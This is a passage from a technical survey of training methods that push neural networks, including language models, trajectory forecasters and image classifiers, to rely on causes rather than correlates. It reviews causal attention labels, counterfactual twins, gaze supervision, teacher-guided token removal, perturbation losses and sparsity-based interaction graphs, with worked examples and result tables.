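The gains on the shifted test do not shrink as the training set grows from 400 to 1,600 cases, whereas the gains in four-by-four Sudoku shrink with more data. The Sudoku labels come from the rules, which make each number depend on its row, column and block. The loss raised accuracy from 77.05% to 87.89% with 200 training puzzles, but only from 92.14% to 92.97% with 5,000. This is probably because Sudoku has no copied inputs, so a model can learn which cells matter from enough puzzles, and the labels only reduce the number of puzzles it needs. In the game, extra records cannot help a model separate weight from clothing size.

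Han and colleagues trained with 686 machine-labelled solutions and gained an average of 1.31 points on six broader tests of mathematics and science. An experiment on three of these tests shows that the gain depends on how attention is measured. Average accuracy was 64.0% with ordinary fine-tuning and 65.9% with the complete method. When the researchers kept the labels but measured attention without weighting it by value vectors, accuracy fell to 61.3%, so adding the causal loss gave worse results than ordinary fine-tuning. They again used one seed, and most of that drop came from one test.

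### Outlines of objects as labels

For images, a causal label can be a segmentation mask, which marks the pixels that belong to an object. Class Activation Map Attention Learning, introduced by Hundal, Dong and colleagues (2026), in *CAMAL*, uses such masks to train image classifiers. Its "attention" is an attribution map for the correct class, computed with a method named Grad-CAM. The added loss is the average value of the map outside the mask minus the average inside it:

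$$L = L_{\text{prediction}} + \lambda\,(\beta - \alpha)$$

Here α is the average attention inside the mask and β the average outside. If attention averages 0.3 inside the outline of a cat and 0.5 outside, the added loss is 0.2. It keeps falling until the map is 1 everywhere on the cat and 0 elsewhere. Earlier losses only reduced attention outside the mask, so a map that covered just the cat's ear would have satisfied them. This loss also raises attention on the rest of the cat, which assumes that the whole object matters. Hundal and colleagues acknowledge that researchers disagree about this.

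They trained six networks on breast ultrasound images, pet photographs and flower photographs. On the pet photographs, training with the masks raised the overlap between the map and the outline from between 4% and 11% to between 67% and 80%, depending on the network. They also removed pixels in order of their map values and recorded the network's confidence. The area under the confidence curve was 13.6% lower than after ordinary training, which suggests that the high-scoring pixels had more influence on the output. Accuracy rose in 16 of the 18 combinations of network and dataset. The largest fall was from 86.6% to 84.0%, for a vision transformer on pets.

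The gains in accuracy may have had little to do with putting attention in the right place, because networks trained with worse labels did about as well. Hundal and colleagues also derived target regions from CLIP, a model trained to match pictures with captions. Their examples show that these regions can be fragmented or lie on the background. After training with the CLIP regions, the overlap with the true outlines was at most 12.5%. Yet these networks were about as accurate as those trained with the masks. The mask-trained networks did better in nine of the 18 combinations, tied in one and did worse in eight. Hundal and colleagues conclude that good masks mainly improve the attention maps. A similar doubt arose about the gains from HINT and SCR, two earlier methods for answering questions about pictures. None of the tests replaced the backgrounds, which would have shown whether the masks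 reduced reliance on them.

In four environments of a shooting game, where the network learns by trial and error, the masks again improved the overlap. The average score was also higher, but the difference was not statistically significant.

### Human rationales within and across domains

In text classification, people can highlight the words that justify a label, known as rationales. In *Learning from Sufficient Rationales*, Kamp, Beinborn and Fokkens (2025) trained four small language models with and without these rationales, on 14 versions of tasks from six datasets. Their added loss is a cross-entropy between the last layer's attention weights and a mask that is 1 for highlighted words and 0 for others. Attention weights sum to 1, so they cannot match a mask with several 1s. With four highlighted words, the loss is lowest when each gets 25% of the attention. The loss therefore pushes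 the model to treat all highlighted words as equally important, which the hinge loss of Causal Attention Tuning does not do.

One task was to recognise whether a sentence contains an argument about a topic such as the minimum wage. The model was tested on topics from training (within the domain) and on new topics (across domains). Words tied to one topic can help only within the domain, so one might expect rationales to help more across domains. The table gives the F1 score with rationales divided by the score without them, so a ratio above 1 is an improvement. F1 combines the share of arguments the model finds with the share of its finds that are correct.

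| Model | Within the domain | Across domains |
|---|---|---|
| BERT | 1.01 | 1.14 |
| ModernBERT | 1.01 | 0.97 |
| Pythia | 0.93 | 0.93 |
| GPT-Neo | 0.99 | 0.97 |

BERT improved as expected, with its F1 score across domains rising from 0.69 to about 0.79, close to the 0.82 it reached within the domain. The confidence interval for the ratio, 1.10 to 1.18, is above 1, though it comes from only three training runs. The other three models got worse on new topics with the same labels and the same kind of loss. Pythia and GPT-Neo process text from left to right, which may make it harder to use highlighted words that come late in a sentence, but this cannot explain ModernBERT's decline, because it attends in both directions like BERT.

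The average effect was positive in six to eight of the 14 versions, depending on the model. The largest ratio, 1.22, was for ModernBERT on hate speech, where its score without rationales was very low. With rationales, it scored only 0.61, less than BERT's 0.66 without them.

Kamp and colleagues also tested whether sufficiency predicts when rationales will help. Sufficiency is the difference between the probability a model assigns to the correct label after reading the full text and after reading only the rationale. A value near zero means the rationale alone is enough. Across the six datasets, BERT seemed to benefit more when this value was low, but the correlation of −0.49 was far from significant (p = 0.33), and the other models showed at most a weak relation.

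For individual texts, they found that a high value went along with correct predictions, the opposite of what they expected. At the extremes, this follows from the definition. With two classes, the difference can exceed 0.5 only if the model gives the correct label a probability above 0.5 when it sees the full text, and so classifies the text correctly. The score is therefore a poor guide to which rationales a developer should train on.

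### What a wrong label does

An attention loss pushes attention onto the inputs labelled as causes without checking whether the labels are correct, so it can identify causes no more accurately than the labels do. In the two-input example, ordinary training puts 43% of the attention on the cause, C, and 57% on the correlate, S.

Suppose we apply the hinge loss from Causal Attention Tuning and label C as the cause. The ratio of C's weight to S's is already 0.75, so a target of 0.3 would change nothing. A target of 2, with a loss term strong enough to enforce it, gives C two thirds of the attention. In the table, the rest of the layer stays fixed.

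| Labelled input | Weight on C | Accuracy in training | Log loss in training | Accuracy with S random | Log loss with S random |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 43% | 95% | 0.119 | 50% | 0.790 |
| C (correct) | 67% | 90% | 0.217 | 90% | 0.428 |
| S (wrong) | 33% | 95% | 0.131 | 50% | 1.114 |

The correct label raises accuracy on the shifted test from 50% to 90%. The wrong label fixes attention on S just as firmly and makes the model more confident in its errors when S is random. On ordinary data, however, the wrong label leaves accuracy at 95% and barely raises the log loss, whereas the correct label lowers accuracy by five percentage points, so a developer who chose between two labellers by accuracy on an ordinary test would pick the wrong one. Even the gain from the correct label depends on keeping the rest of the layer fixed, because a network that can also change its value vectors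 may reach the attention target without changing its predictions.

Occasional random errors do less damage. Suppose 93% of the training cases label C, and the others label S at random. The layer uses the same weights in every case, so with r as the ratio of C's weight to S's, the average hinge loss is

$$0.93\,\max(0,\,2-r) + 0.07\,\max(0,\,2-1/r)$$

Its minimum is at r = 2, the same as with perfect labels. In this example, the majority of the labels determines the attention. An error that a labeller makes every time does not average out, and a larger network could also learn errors that occur only with certain words or kinds of scene.

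This limits what a check of label accuracy can establish. For C²DLM, two people with science degrees examined 50 of the machine-labelled solutions. The labelling had failed in two. For the other 48, they judged whether each listed set of causes accounted for its effect, and gave average scores of 94.84% and 92.02%. One found 31 of the 311 sets at least partly wrong or incomplete, and the other found 40. The averages do not show whether these errors follow a pattern. The check also concerned the logic of written solutions, where a reader can verify each step. Deciding what caused an event in the world is harder.

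Annotators often disagree about which inputs matter, so researchers also need a rule for combining their labels. For hate speech, Kamp and colleagues compared highlighting a word if any annotator marked it (the inclusive rule) with highlighting it only if all of them did (the strict rule). The inclusive rule gave larger average gains in three of the four models and the same gain in the fourth. For ModernBERT, the ratio was 1.22 with the inclusive rule and 1.14 with the strict one, though the confidence intervals overlap. Under the strict rule, the loss moves attention away from every disputed word, including those that matter. The inclusive rule, however, keeps mistaken labels. Roelofs and colleagues could safely accept a single vote in their traffic test, but in training, the loss would teach the model to attend to every falsely marked car.

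Han and colleagues warn that even well-meaning experts can introduce biases absent from the training data. Someone could also do this deliberately, for example by labelling features as causes when they only correlate with the outcome.

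## Contrastive losses built on changed or removed inputs

Losses built on changed inputs compare what the network computes for a case before and after one input is changed or removed, rather than setting a target for attention. The loss penalises any difference between the two results if that input is not a cause, and a difference that is too small if it is. When the loss compares outputs, it acts directly on model influence.

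Researchers have taken the information about causes from a simulator, drivers' eye movements and a larger language model. For photographs, *Towards Robust Classification Model by Counterfactual and Invariant Data Generation* (2021) uses human knowledge of which region shows the object to create new training pictures, changing either that region or the background.

### A flipped twin in the two-input example

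In the two-input example, suppose we give every training case a twin with the same cause C and the same label Y but the opposite correlate S. S agrees with the label in 95% of the original cases and 5% of the twins, which makes exactly half of the enlarged training set. C still agrees with the label 90% of the time. The best predictor is now

$$\ln\frac{P(Y=+1 \mid C,S)}{P(Y=-1 \mid C,S)} \approx 2.20\,C + 0\cdot S$$

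S has become uninformative, so the model can only lower its loss by using C.

Even a few twins can change which label the model predicts. If a share t of the cases has a twin, S agrees with the label in (0.95 + 0.05t)/(1 + t) of the enlarged set. This falls below 90% once t exceeds about 6%, and the predicted label then follows C whenever S and C disagree. S still affects the model's confidence until every case has a twin.

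A developer can also keep the original training set and penalise the difference between each case and its twin:

$$L = L_{\text{prediction}} + \lambda\,\big(f(C,S) - f(C,-S)\big)^2$$

Here f is the predicted log-odds. If f = w_C C + w_S S, the penalty is 4λw_S². The network can reduce this penalty by putting less attention on S or by shrinking S's value vector. Both changes reduce the influence of S.

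Keeping the label in the twin assumes that Y would have been the same if S had been different. This is true in the forward world, C → Y → S. In the reversed world, S → Y → C, setting S to +1 instead of −1 raises the probability of Y = +1 from 0.05 to 0.95, so in at least 90% of cases Y would change with S and the twin's label is false. Both worlds produce the same records and hence the same twins, so training produces the same model. The table shows the model's accuracy when the shifted test randomises the correlate, which is S in the forward world and C in the reversed world.

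| Training | Forward world, ordinary test | Forward world, shifted test | Reversed world, ordinary test | Reversed world, shifted test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Without twins | 95% | 50% | 95% | 95% |
| With twins | 90% | 90% | 90% | 50% |

Training on the twins corrects the model in one world and badly damages it in the other. The loss therefore guarantees control over model influence only for the kinds of change made in training, and that control helps only if the assumed outcome of each change is right.

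*Selecting Data Augmentation for Simulating Interventions* (2020) formally states that an edited input can stand in for a real intervention when editing the recorded input gives the same result as intervening on the underlying feature before the data are generated. For example, pasting a bird onto a new background would qualify if the result looked like a photograph of the same bird taken there. Whether an edit qualifies depends on how the data are generated, so a developer has to make assumptions about that process.

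### Influence in a simulated crowd

A simulator can compute the outcome of each change, so researchers don't have to guess it. Rahimi and colleagues based their added losses on the simulated crowd they had used to test forecasting models. In the simulator, ORCA, pedestrians walk towards their goals and avoid one another. The effect E_i of a neighbour i is the average distance between the main pedestrian's paths with and without that neighbour.

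A neighbour is non-causal if this effect is below 0.02 and a cause if it is above 0.1. Neighbours in between belong to neither group. In the simulator, pedestrians see only nearby people within a 210-degree field of view. A cause is direct if the main pedestrian can see it during at least one time step, and indirect if it is never visible. An indirect cause might be an elderly pedestrian who makes someone else change course, and that person then forces the main pedestrian to slow down.

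The forecasting model's encoder turns a scene into an internal representation, from which a decoder computes the path. For the added loss, a small extra network turns the same representation into a vector p. With p_∅ for the full scene and p_i for the scene without neighbour i, the distance between them is

$$d_i = 1 - \frac{p_\varnothing \cdot p_i}{\lVert p_\varnothing\rVert\,\lVert p_i\rVert}$$

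The contrastive loss compares the distance d⁺ for one cause with the distances for non-causal neighbours:

$$L_{\text{contrast}} = -\ln\frac{e^{d^+/\tau}}{e^{d^+/\tau} + \sum_{k\ \text{non-causal}} e^{d_k/\tau}}$$

The number τ sets how sharply the loss reacts to differences. Suppose τ is 0.1 and there is one non-causal neighbour. If removing either person moves the vector by 0.1, the loss is 0.69. If removing the cause moves it by 0.3 instead, the loss falls to 0.13. (The printed formula sums over neighbours with large effects, which contradicts the researchers' explanation.)

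This loss treats all causes alike, whether they shift the path by a few centimetres or by metres. The ranking loss also uses the sizes of the effects. It takes two neighbours with E_i < E_j and penalises the model unless d_j exceeds d_i by at least a margin m:

$$L_{\text{ranking}} = \max(0,\; d_i - d_j + m)$$

The margin was only 0.001, so distances of 0.100, 0.101 and 0.102 would fully satisfy the loss for three neighbours with effects of 0, 0.3 and 1.2. The loss therefore constrains the order of the effects but not their sizes.

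Both losses act on p, but the forecast comes from the decoder, so a low loss does not guarantee that the forecast responds correctly. Rahimi and colleagues therefore fine-tuned AutoBots with each loss and repeated their earlier test, averaging the results over five random seeds. Both losses reduced the gap between the forecast change and the true effect, and the ranking loss did better for both small and large effects. The ranking loss also beat a simpler method, similar to the flipped twins, that deletes non-causal neighbours from training scenes and keeps the original path.

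The researchers then used two kinds of scene absent from training. One had about 30 pedestrians instead of 13, with more non-causal people walking behind the main pedestrian. The other replaced the open area with a narrow street. The ranking loss generally gave the lowest forecasting error in both. These tests show that the model forecasts paths more accurately in unfamiliar crowds. They are weaker evidence that it stopped relying on a particular correlate, because neither test isolates one and breaks its link with the path.

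Nobody can rerun a real street scene without one pedestrian. For real recordings, Rahimi and colleagues therefore trained on two tasks together:

$$L = L_{\text{prediction}}^{\text{real}} + \alpha\,L_{\text{causal}}^{\text{simulated}}$$

The first term is the ordinary forecasting loss on real scenes, and the second is the contrastive or ranking loss on simulated ones. The table gives the average forecasting error in metres on ETH-UCY, a set of pedestrian recordings from five scenes.

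| Added to AutoBots | 25% of the real data | 50% | 100% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0.539 | 0.525 | 0.517 |
| Simulated scenes as ordinary training data | 0.542 | 0.523 | 0.507 |
| The same, with non-causal neighbours deleted | 0.539 | 0.523 | 0.508 |
| Contrastive loss | 0.532 | 0.520 | 0.509 |
| Ranking loss | 0.516 | 0.499 | 0.494 |

With a quarter of the real data, the ranking loss matches plain AutoBots trained on all of it, though the other three quarters improve plain AutoBots by only 0.022 metres. When all the real data are available, the contrastive loss does no better than adding the simulated scenes as ordinary training data. On recordings of basketball players, the contrastive loss lowered the error from 0.562 to 0.550 and the ranking loss lowered it to 0.544, while adding simulated scenes as ordinary data raised it to 0.567.

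ORCA forecasts real pedestrians badly, with an average error of 1.28 metres on ETH-UCY. The ranking loss may still work because it uses only the order of the effects, which could be more realistic than the simulated paths. Rahimi and colleagues suggest that differences in speed and curvature make those paths less useful as ordinary training data. However, the true effects in the real recordings are unknown, so lower errors do not prove that the model learned them. The simulator's rules could also be wrong for real people. For example, a simulated pedestrian never reacts to someone directly behind, so the loss would train the model to ignore that person even where a real pedestrian would step aside.

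### Where drivers look

Human drivers' gaze is another source of labels, because drivers tend to look at what matters for their next decision. *Gaze Supervision for Mitigating Causal Confusion in Driving Agents* (Biswas, Pardhi and colleagues, 2024) used gaze to fine-tune a network that drives in CARLA, a traffic simulator. The network sometimes stopped at a red light, then set off when the opposing traffic moved, although its own light was still red. Seven people drove in a virtual-reality version of the simulator while a device tracked their eyes. After exclusions for motion sickness and recording faults, 17 routes remained, totalling about 70 minutes of driving.

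For each set of camera images x, the researchers made two blurred copies. In x_gaze they blurred the regions the driver had looked at, and in x_rest everything else. With φ as the network's output and α as the margin, the loss is

$$L = \max\big(0,\; \lVert\varphi(x)-\varphi(x_{\text{rest}})\rVert^2 - \lVert\varphi(x)-\varphi(x_{\text{gaze}})\rVert^2 + \alpha\big)$$

This triplet loss has the same form as the ranking loss, but it acts on the output. It requires only that blurring the gazed-at regions change the output more than blurring the other regions does, so it needs no correct driving action for the blurred images. The loss can be zero even when the model relies considerably on the other regions. For example, with α = 1, the loss is zero if blurring the gazed-at regions changes the output by 5 and blurring the other regions changes it by 3.

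The original network had a driving score of 7.01 out of 100. Fine-tuning on the additional human driving raised it to 7.81, and adding the gaze loss raised it to 9.61. The regions with the most influence on the output also overlapped more with the drivers' gaze (0.18 instead of 0.12, out of a maximum of 1). All three networks drive poorly, and Biswas and colleagues do not report how much the results vary between training runs.

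A later comparison found that the contrastive gaze loss helped little outside driving. Banayeeanzade, Bahrani and colleagues (2025), in *GABRIL*, recorded people playing 15 Atari games and trained networks to imitate them. In one version of each game, the training images also showed the player's previous action, which predicts the next action without being a reason for it. Across the games, the contrastive loss improved on plain imitation by an average of 0.6%, while the researchers' own method, GABRIL, improved on plain imitation by 27.1%. GABRIL changes no inputs and trains the activation map of the network's last convolutional layer to match the gaze, much like the attention losses with causal labels. In the CARLA driving simulator, the contrastive loss came second to GABRIL, whose gain was 76% larger, but this comparison used only one trained network per method.

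Banayeeanzade and colleagues tuned the settings of every method, so poor tuning of the rival loss is not an obvious explanation. The blur could be part of the reason. It removes fine detail but leaves colour and brightness, so a blurred indicator may still reveal the previous action. The loss would then reduce the influence of the indicator's details but not of the colour and brightness that reveal the action.

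Both methods also depend on people looking only at causes. Banayeeanzade and colleagues explicitly assume that the distribution of gaze stays the same when correlates change and causes do not, though they acknowledge that even experts get distracted. A driver may also notice a car at the edge of her vision without looking at it, and the triplet loss would then treat that car as unimportant.

### Tokens that a teacher model ignores

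In distillation, a small "student" language model learns to reproduce the output probabilities of a larger "teacher". Guo, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Learning to Focus*, use the teacher to find tokens that distract the student as well. Their method, LeaF, has the following steps:

1. Select training problems that the teacher solves and the student does not.
2. For each token, measure how strongly a small change in it would affect each model's loss, and rescale the results to run from 0 to 1 within each model.
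3. Subtract the student's value from the teacher's, and mark the tokens with the lowest differences, to which the student is much more sensitive than the teacher.
4. Keep a marked token only if both models solve the problem without it.
5. Remove one continuous stretch of these tokens at a time, and add each shortened problem to the training data.

The student then learns to match the teacher on the original problem X and on the problem without the removed tokens A:

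$$L = \lambda\,D_{\text{KL}}\big(p_T(y\mid X)\,\Vert\,p_S(y\mid X)\big) + (1-\lambda)\,D_{\text{KL}}\big(p_T(y\mid X\setminus A)\,\Vert\,p_S(y\mid X\setminus A)\big)$$

Here p_T and p_S are the teacher's and student's output probabilities, and D_KL measures how far apart they are. If removing the tokens changes the teacher's output, the student learns to change its output in the same way. The loss doesn't compare the student's two outputs with each other. The teacher determines both which tokens are removed and what the student should output without them.

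The table shows average accuracy in percent on three sets of mathematics problems and three sets of programming tasks. The LeaF results are for the full version, which also removes tokens from earlier parts of the solution.

| Student | Mathematics, plain distillation | Mathematics, LeaF | Code, plain distillation | Code, LeaF |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2, 1B | 33.0 | 34.7 | 17.4 | 19.8 |
| Llama 3.2, 3B | 50.3 | 53.2 | 31.9 | 34.5 |
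| Qwen2.5-Math, 1.5B | 60.4 | 62.5 | 19.8 | 21.9 |

Most of the improvement in mathematics comes from distillation, which raised the 1B model from 25.0% to 33.0%. LeaF added another 1.7 points, with about seven more correct answers on the 674 Olympiad problems. Guo and colleagues do not report variation between runs, but all six averages improved.

They also removed the same number of tokens at random, which lowered accuracy below plain distillation on two of the three mathematics sets and raised it slightly on the third. The gain therefore depends on which tokens are removed, not merely on training with shortened problems. But random removal can delete a number that the solution needs, whereas LeaF removes tokens that affect the teacher comparatively little. A stricter control would remove other tokens that have little effect on the teacher. If this worked equally well, the student's excessive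 sensitivity to the tokens LeaF removes would not explain the gain.

Guo and colleagues call the removed tokens "confounding" and draw them as causes of misleading correlations, but a student's disagreement with its teacher does not show that they are. The student may need a token because it solves the problem differently, or the teacher may overlook a relevant word. The rescaling in the third step guarantees that at least one token in every problem falls below the threshold, however small the disagreement. The fourth step filters these candidates, but a weak model's answer can change after almost any edit, so solving the problem without a token is poor evidence that the token caused the original mistake.

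In the two-input example, suppose the teacher follows the correlate S and the student follows the cause C. The teacher is then more accurate on ordinary data. In the cases that only the teacher gets right, the student is sensitive to C and the teacher is not, so LeaF would mark C for removal. Training without C would push the student towards S. If both models followed S, they would agree, and LeaF would miss the correlate.

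Another result fits the confounding explanation poorly. When the researchers removed all the marked tokens in a problem at once, the 1B model scored 34.2% on one mathematics test, compared with 34.0% with plain distillation and 37.4% when they removed one stretch at a time. The 3B model's score fell from 50.0% to 49.2%. The researchers suspect that removing all the marked tokens at once makes the text incoherent. Removing one stretch at a time might also work better because it can create several training examples from one problem.

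### Gradient penalties and perturbations

When people have marked irrelevant regions of an image, a developer can penalise the network's gradient with respect to those regions. This makes tiny changes harmless at the training examples, but a larger change may still have a strong effect. In the two-input example, consider a model that computes

$$f(C,S) = 2.20\,C + 2.94\cdot\frac{S\,(3-S^2)}{2}$$

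At S = +1 and S = −1, the last fraction equals S and its slope is zero. The gradient penalty for S is therefore zero on every training case, yet the model makes the same predictions as the original best predictor. Comparing the model's output on each case with its output on the same case with S flipped would reveal the model's dependence on S.

Heo, Piratla and colleagues (2023), in *Use Perturbations when Learning from Explanations*, prove a related result for a smooth family of models: gradient penalties suppress an irrelevant input everywhere only if the whole model is very smooth. They propose changing the marked region during training and keeping the label:

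$$L = \ell(f(x),y) + \alpha \max_{\lVert\epsilon\rVert_\infty \le \kappa} \ell\big(f(x+\epsilon\odot m),y\big)$$

Here ℓ is the prediction loss, the mask m is 1 in the irrelevant region and 0 elsewhere, and κ limits the change to each pixel. Because of the maximum, training uses the most damaging change within this limit. The researchers approximate the maximum by searching for that change step by step, or by calculating bounds on the effect of all permitted changes. A simpler version adds random noise.

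They tested the methods on three tasks with a known correlate. In the first, each image combines a handwritten digit with a simple coloured pattern that reveals the label in training but indicates a wrong label in testing. The second task is to recognise diseased leaves without using the background. In the third, about half of the pictures of harmless skin lesions contain a colourful patch, and none of the pictures of cancer do. The table gives the percentage accuracy, averaged for the digits and for the worst-performing group in the other two tasks.

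| Training | Digits | Leaves | Skin lesions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 15.1 | 54.8 | 55.9 |
| Gradient penalty | 72.5 | 68.2 | 60.2 |
| Random noise | 29.5 | 64.5 | 55.2 |
| Search for damaging changes | 67.6 | 78.5 | 64.4 |
| Search and gradient penalty | 96.9 | 76.7 | 67.5 |

Random noise works badly on the digits because the pattern covers half the image. Heo and colleagues analyse a similar case, in which D irrelevant inputs each equal the label and one relevant input equals the label plus noise with variance 1/K. After training with random noise, a linear model gives the relevant input a weight of K/(K + D). If K is 10, this weight is one half with 10 irrelevant inputs and one tenth with 90. Independent noise averages out across many irrelevant inputs, so their combined signal survives. Damaging changes are also harder to find when there are many inputs, which may be why adding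 the gradient penalty helped so much.

Heo and colleagues also compared a search for damaging input changes with a loss on attention maps, using a small vision transformer on the digits. Accuracy was 10.0% after ordinary training, 19.0% with the attention loss and 64.6% with the search. The Atari result was the opposite, as the loss that matched activations to gaze did far better than the one that compared blurred images. The tasks and networks differ, and so do the input changes. A search finds pixel changes that currently mislead the network, whereas a fixed blur may leave the useful part of a correlate visible.

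Even the search covers only some changes. The network trained with it was 99.0% accurate on pictures of harmless lesions with a patch. When the researchers replaced the patch with the average colour, accuracy fell to 62.2%, although they had trained the network to withstand changes to that region. For the network trained with calculated bounds, accuracy fell from 98.5% to 81.6%. Both results had standard deviations of about 17 points across three runs. The researchers correctly assumed that the patch has no bearing on the diagnosis, but the changes used in training had not prepared the networks for its removal.

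### Edits that leave out some of the causes

For text, people can make the changes by hand, editing each sentence just enough to change its label, and the model is trained on both versions. In the two-input example, this corresponds to flipping C and Y and keeping S, which also makes S agree with the label half the time. If there were a second cause that the editors left unchanged, it too would agree with the label only half the time, and the model would learn to ignore it along with S.

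Joshi and He (2021), in *An Investigation of the (In)effectiveness of Counterfactually Augmented Data*, prove that adding examples with such incomplete edits can increase a linear model's error. In their model, some features have a stable relation to the label and others have an unstable one. Under their assumptions, the error increases if the edited features carry less than about 77% of the stable signal.

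They found the same problem with real sentences. The task was to decide whether one sentence follows from another, for example whether a description of a scene implies that "the two children are eating something". Changing "eating" to "drinking" alters the answer, but so does changing "two" to "three". The table shows accuracy in percent, averaged over five runs, for models trained on 1,400 examples and tested on different kinds of edit.

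| Training examples | Tested on replaced words | Tested on inserted words | Tested on negation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary, no edits | 75.2 | 74.9 | 69.3 |
| With replaced words | 79.7 | 68.6 | 66.0 |
| With inserted words | 67.8 | 79.3 | 55.0 |

Training on each kind of edit helped on tests of the same kind and hurt on tests of other kinds. This trade-off isn't inevitable, because in a second task, answering yes/no questions about a passage, training with replaced words improved accuracy on all five kinds of edit tested. More varied edits also helped models on a different dataset when the amount of training data stayed the same.

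Editors' choice of replacement also matters. *Bias Challenges in Counterfactual Data Augmentation* (2022) shows that a model can still depend on a context if the edited examples use only the most likely alternative, and recommends covering all the likely ones. *Causal Inference in Natural Language Processing* (2021) points out that editors must first decide which other parts of a text would change along with the edited one. If each editor decides this by intuition, it is hard to say what robustness the training guarantees. Edits can also create new correlates of the label. Joshi and He found that the edited sentence pairs strengthened an existing link between negation words and the label, so a model could learn to look for "not" instead of comparing the two sentences.

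## Losses that assume influence is sparse or stable

Causal labels, simulators and edited inputs all require someone to know which inputs matter. Other losses rely instead on a general assumption about causes. Some penalise a model for using many inputs, on the assumption that only a few influence each outcome. Others penalise a model for relying on relations that vary from place to place, on the assumption that a cause has the same relation to the outcome everywhere, while a correlate's relation varies.

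### A sparse graph of road users

Ahmadi, Mercurius and colleagues (2024), in *Curb Your Attention*, applied the assumption of few causes to traffic forecasting. Their model, CRiTIC, contains a separate network that examines the past movements of all road users. For each pair, it computes a gate e between 0 and 1 that estimates whether road user j influences road user i. The gates then modify the attention layers:

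$$\text{output}_i = \sum_j a_{ij}\, e_{ij}\, v_j \;+\; \alpha \sum_j a_{ij}\,(1-e_{ij})\, n_j$$

Here a is the attention weight, v is a rescaled value vector, n is random noise and α is the noise strength. In the earlier traffic example, the second car had 67% of the attention and the pedestrian had 24%. If their gates are 0.1 and 0.9, the second car contributes 0.067 times its value vector and 0.60α times a noise vector. The pedestrian contributes 0.216 times its value vector and 0.024α times a noise vector. The model can therefore reduce the noise by moving attention to road users with open gates. After training, Ahmadi and colleagues switch the noise off and use an adjustable threshold to set each gate to 0 or 1.

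The model could also avoid the noise by opening every gate. To prevent this, an added loss compares the probability q of an open gate with a low target p:

$$L_{\text{sparse}} = q \ln\frac{q}{p} + (1-q)\ln\frac{1-q}{1-p}$$

With a target of 10%, the loss is 0.51 if q is 50% and zero if q is 10%. It limits how many gates open but doesn't determine which ones. The forecasting loss and an extra task do that. In the extra task, the model reconstructs hidden parts of a road user's movements from the movements of its linked neighbours.

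Ahmadi and colleagues justify this design with Granger causality. A variable X Granger-causes Y if the past of X improves predictions of Y made from the past of Y alone. The definition requires only prediction, so mere correlates can also meet it, such as a car that reacts sooner than another to an unrecorded traffic light. The researchers leave such hidden common causes to future work.

They tested CRiTIC by deleting all non-causal road users, as Roelofs and colleagues had done. The table compares it with MTR, the forecasting model they built it on. Errors are in metres.

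| Model | Error, full scene | Average change per scene | Change relative to error |
|---|---|---|---|
| MTR | 0.339 | 0.073 | 21.5% |
| CRiTIC, 20% of links kept | 0.362 | 0.058 | 16.0% |
| CRiTIC, 4% of links kept | 0.389 | 0.039 | 9.9% |

The paper's claim of up to 54% better robustness comes from comparing 9.9% with 21.5%. Measured in metres, the change was 47% smaller, and the error on complete scenes was 15% higher. On Waymo's standard benchmark, though, CRiTIC was about as accurate as MTR.

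A model with fewer links will usually react less to deletions, whichever links it keeps. Ahmadi and colleagues point out that a model that ignored all other road users would be perfectly robust, and they recommend reporting robustness together with the share of links the model keeps. Comparing the gates with the human labels is more informative. When the gates were used to rank causes above other road users, the area under the precision-recall curve was 0.373 out of 1. Random gates would score about 0.13 if people marked 13% of road users as causes. The graph therefore agrees with people much more than chance would, but is still far from matching their labels.

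CRiTIC remained more robust than the other models even when the researchers opened all the gates after training. They suspect that training had already moved the attention weights towards the road users whose gates had been open, which would mean that the noise changed attention itself.

The cross-domain test used INTERACTION, a set of recordings from 11 locations, and evaluated the models on locations and driving situations absent from training. The reported improvement of up to 29% refers to the gap between errors in unfamiliar and familiar places, which was 0.28 metres for MTR and 0.20 for CRiTIC. More than half of this reduction arose because CRiTIC did worse than MTR in familiar places, with an average error of 0.19 metres compared with 0.14. In unfamiliar places, CRiTIC's average error was 0.39 metres and MTR's was 0.42, and both had an error of 1.07 metres at the end of the path.

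### Counting paths through the layers

In *SPARTAN*, Lei, Schölkopf and Posner (2024) built the links into the attention layer of a model that predicts the next state of each object in a scene. They argue that ordinary attention weights are a poor guide to causes because a model can predict well as long as the cause gets some attention, even if irrelevant objects get more. SPARTAN therefore samples a link from object j to object i with probability σ(qᵢ·kⱼ), where σ is the sigmoid function. Without that link, no information passes from j to i in that layer.

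Information can still take a detour through several layers. If car B receives information from a pedestrian in layer 1, and car A receives information from car B in layer 2, then car A can react to the pedestrian without a direct link. Lei and colleagues count all such paths by multiplying the layers' link matrices, after adding the identity matrix I because each object also keeps its own information:

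$$\bar A = (A^{L}+I)\cdots(A^{2}+I)(A^{1}+I)$$

Training minimises the expected number of paths while keeping the prediction loss at or below that of a model with all links. It therefore removes only links that the model doesn't need to match that loss.

In simulation, SPARTAN's learned graph differed from the true one by an average of 1.5 links in a version of the game Pong and 1.2 in a physics puzzle. An ordinary transformer's graph differed by 6.4 and 6.3, even though the researchers used the true graphs to choose its best attention threshold. In Waymo's traffic recordings, the difference from the human labels fell from 10.6 links to 6.8. Forecasting accuracy was similar or slightly better throughout. Deleting non-causal road users changed the error by less than the 22% that Roelofs and colleagues had reached by deleting road users during training.

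In the simulations, the model had sources of causal information besides sparsity. The training data came from several environments with altered physics, such as stronger gravity, and the model knew which environment each case came from. It also received the objects already separated. Lei and colleagues do not claim that their method identifies causal graphs in general. In the 2024 abstract of *SPARTAN*, they described what the model learns as "local causal structures", but in the abstract of the NeurIPS conference version they called it "context-dependent interaction structures". *Disentangling Dynamical Systems* (2026) reuses the path penalty to learn which parameters of a physical system affect which of its parts.

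### Attention as a detector of actual causes

An actual cause is something that made a difference to one particular event. Standard definitions can include too much. For example, if flowers wither because nobody watered them, the Queen of England counts as a cause, since she could have watered them. *Automated Discovery of Functional Actual Causes in Complex Environments* (Chuck, Vaidyanathan and colleagues, 2024) narrows the definition to inputs that matter in the kind of situation that occurred. An obstacle directly in front of a block is then a cause of where the block stops, but one far behind it is not.

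The JACI algorithm trains two networks together. One selects a set of inputs for each situation, and the other predicts the outcome from those inputs alone. The loss is the number of selected inputs plus β times the prediction error.

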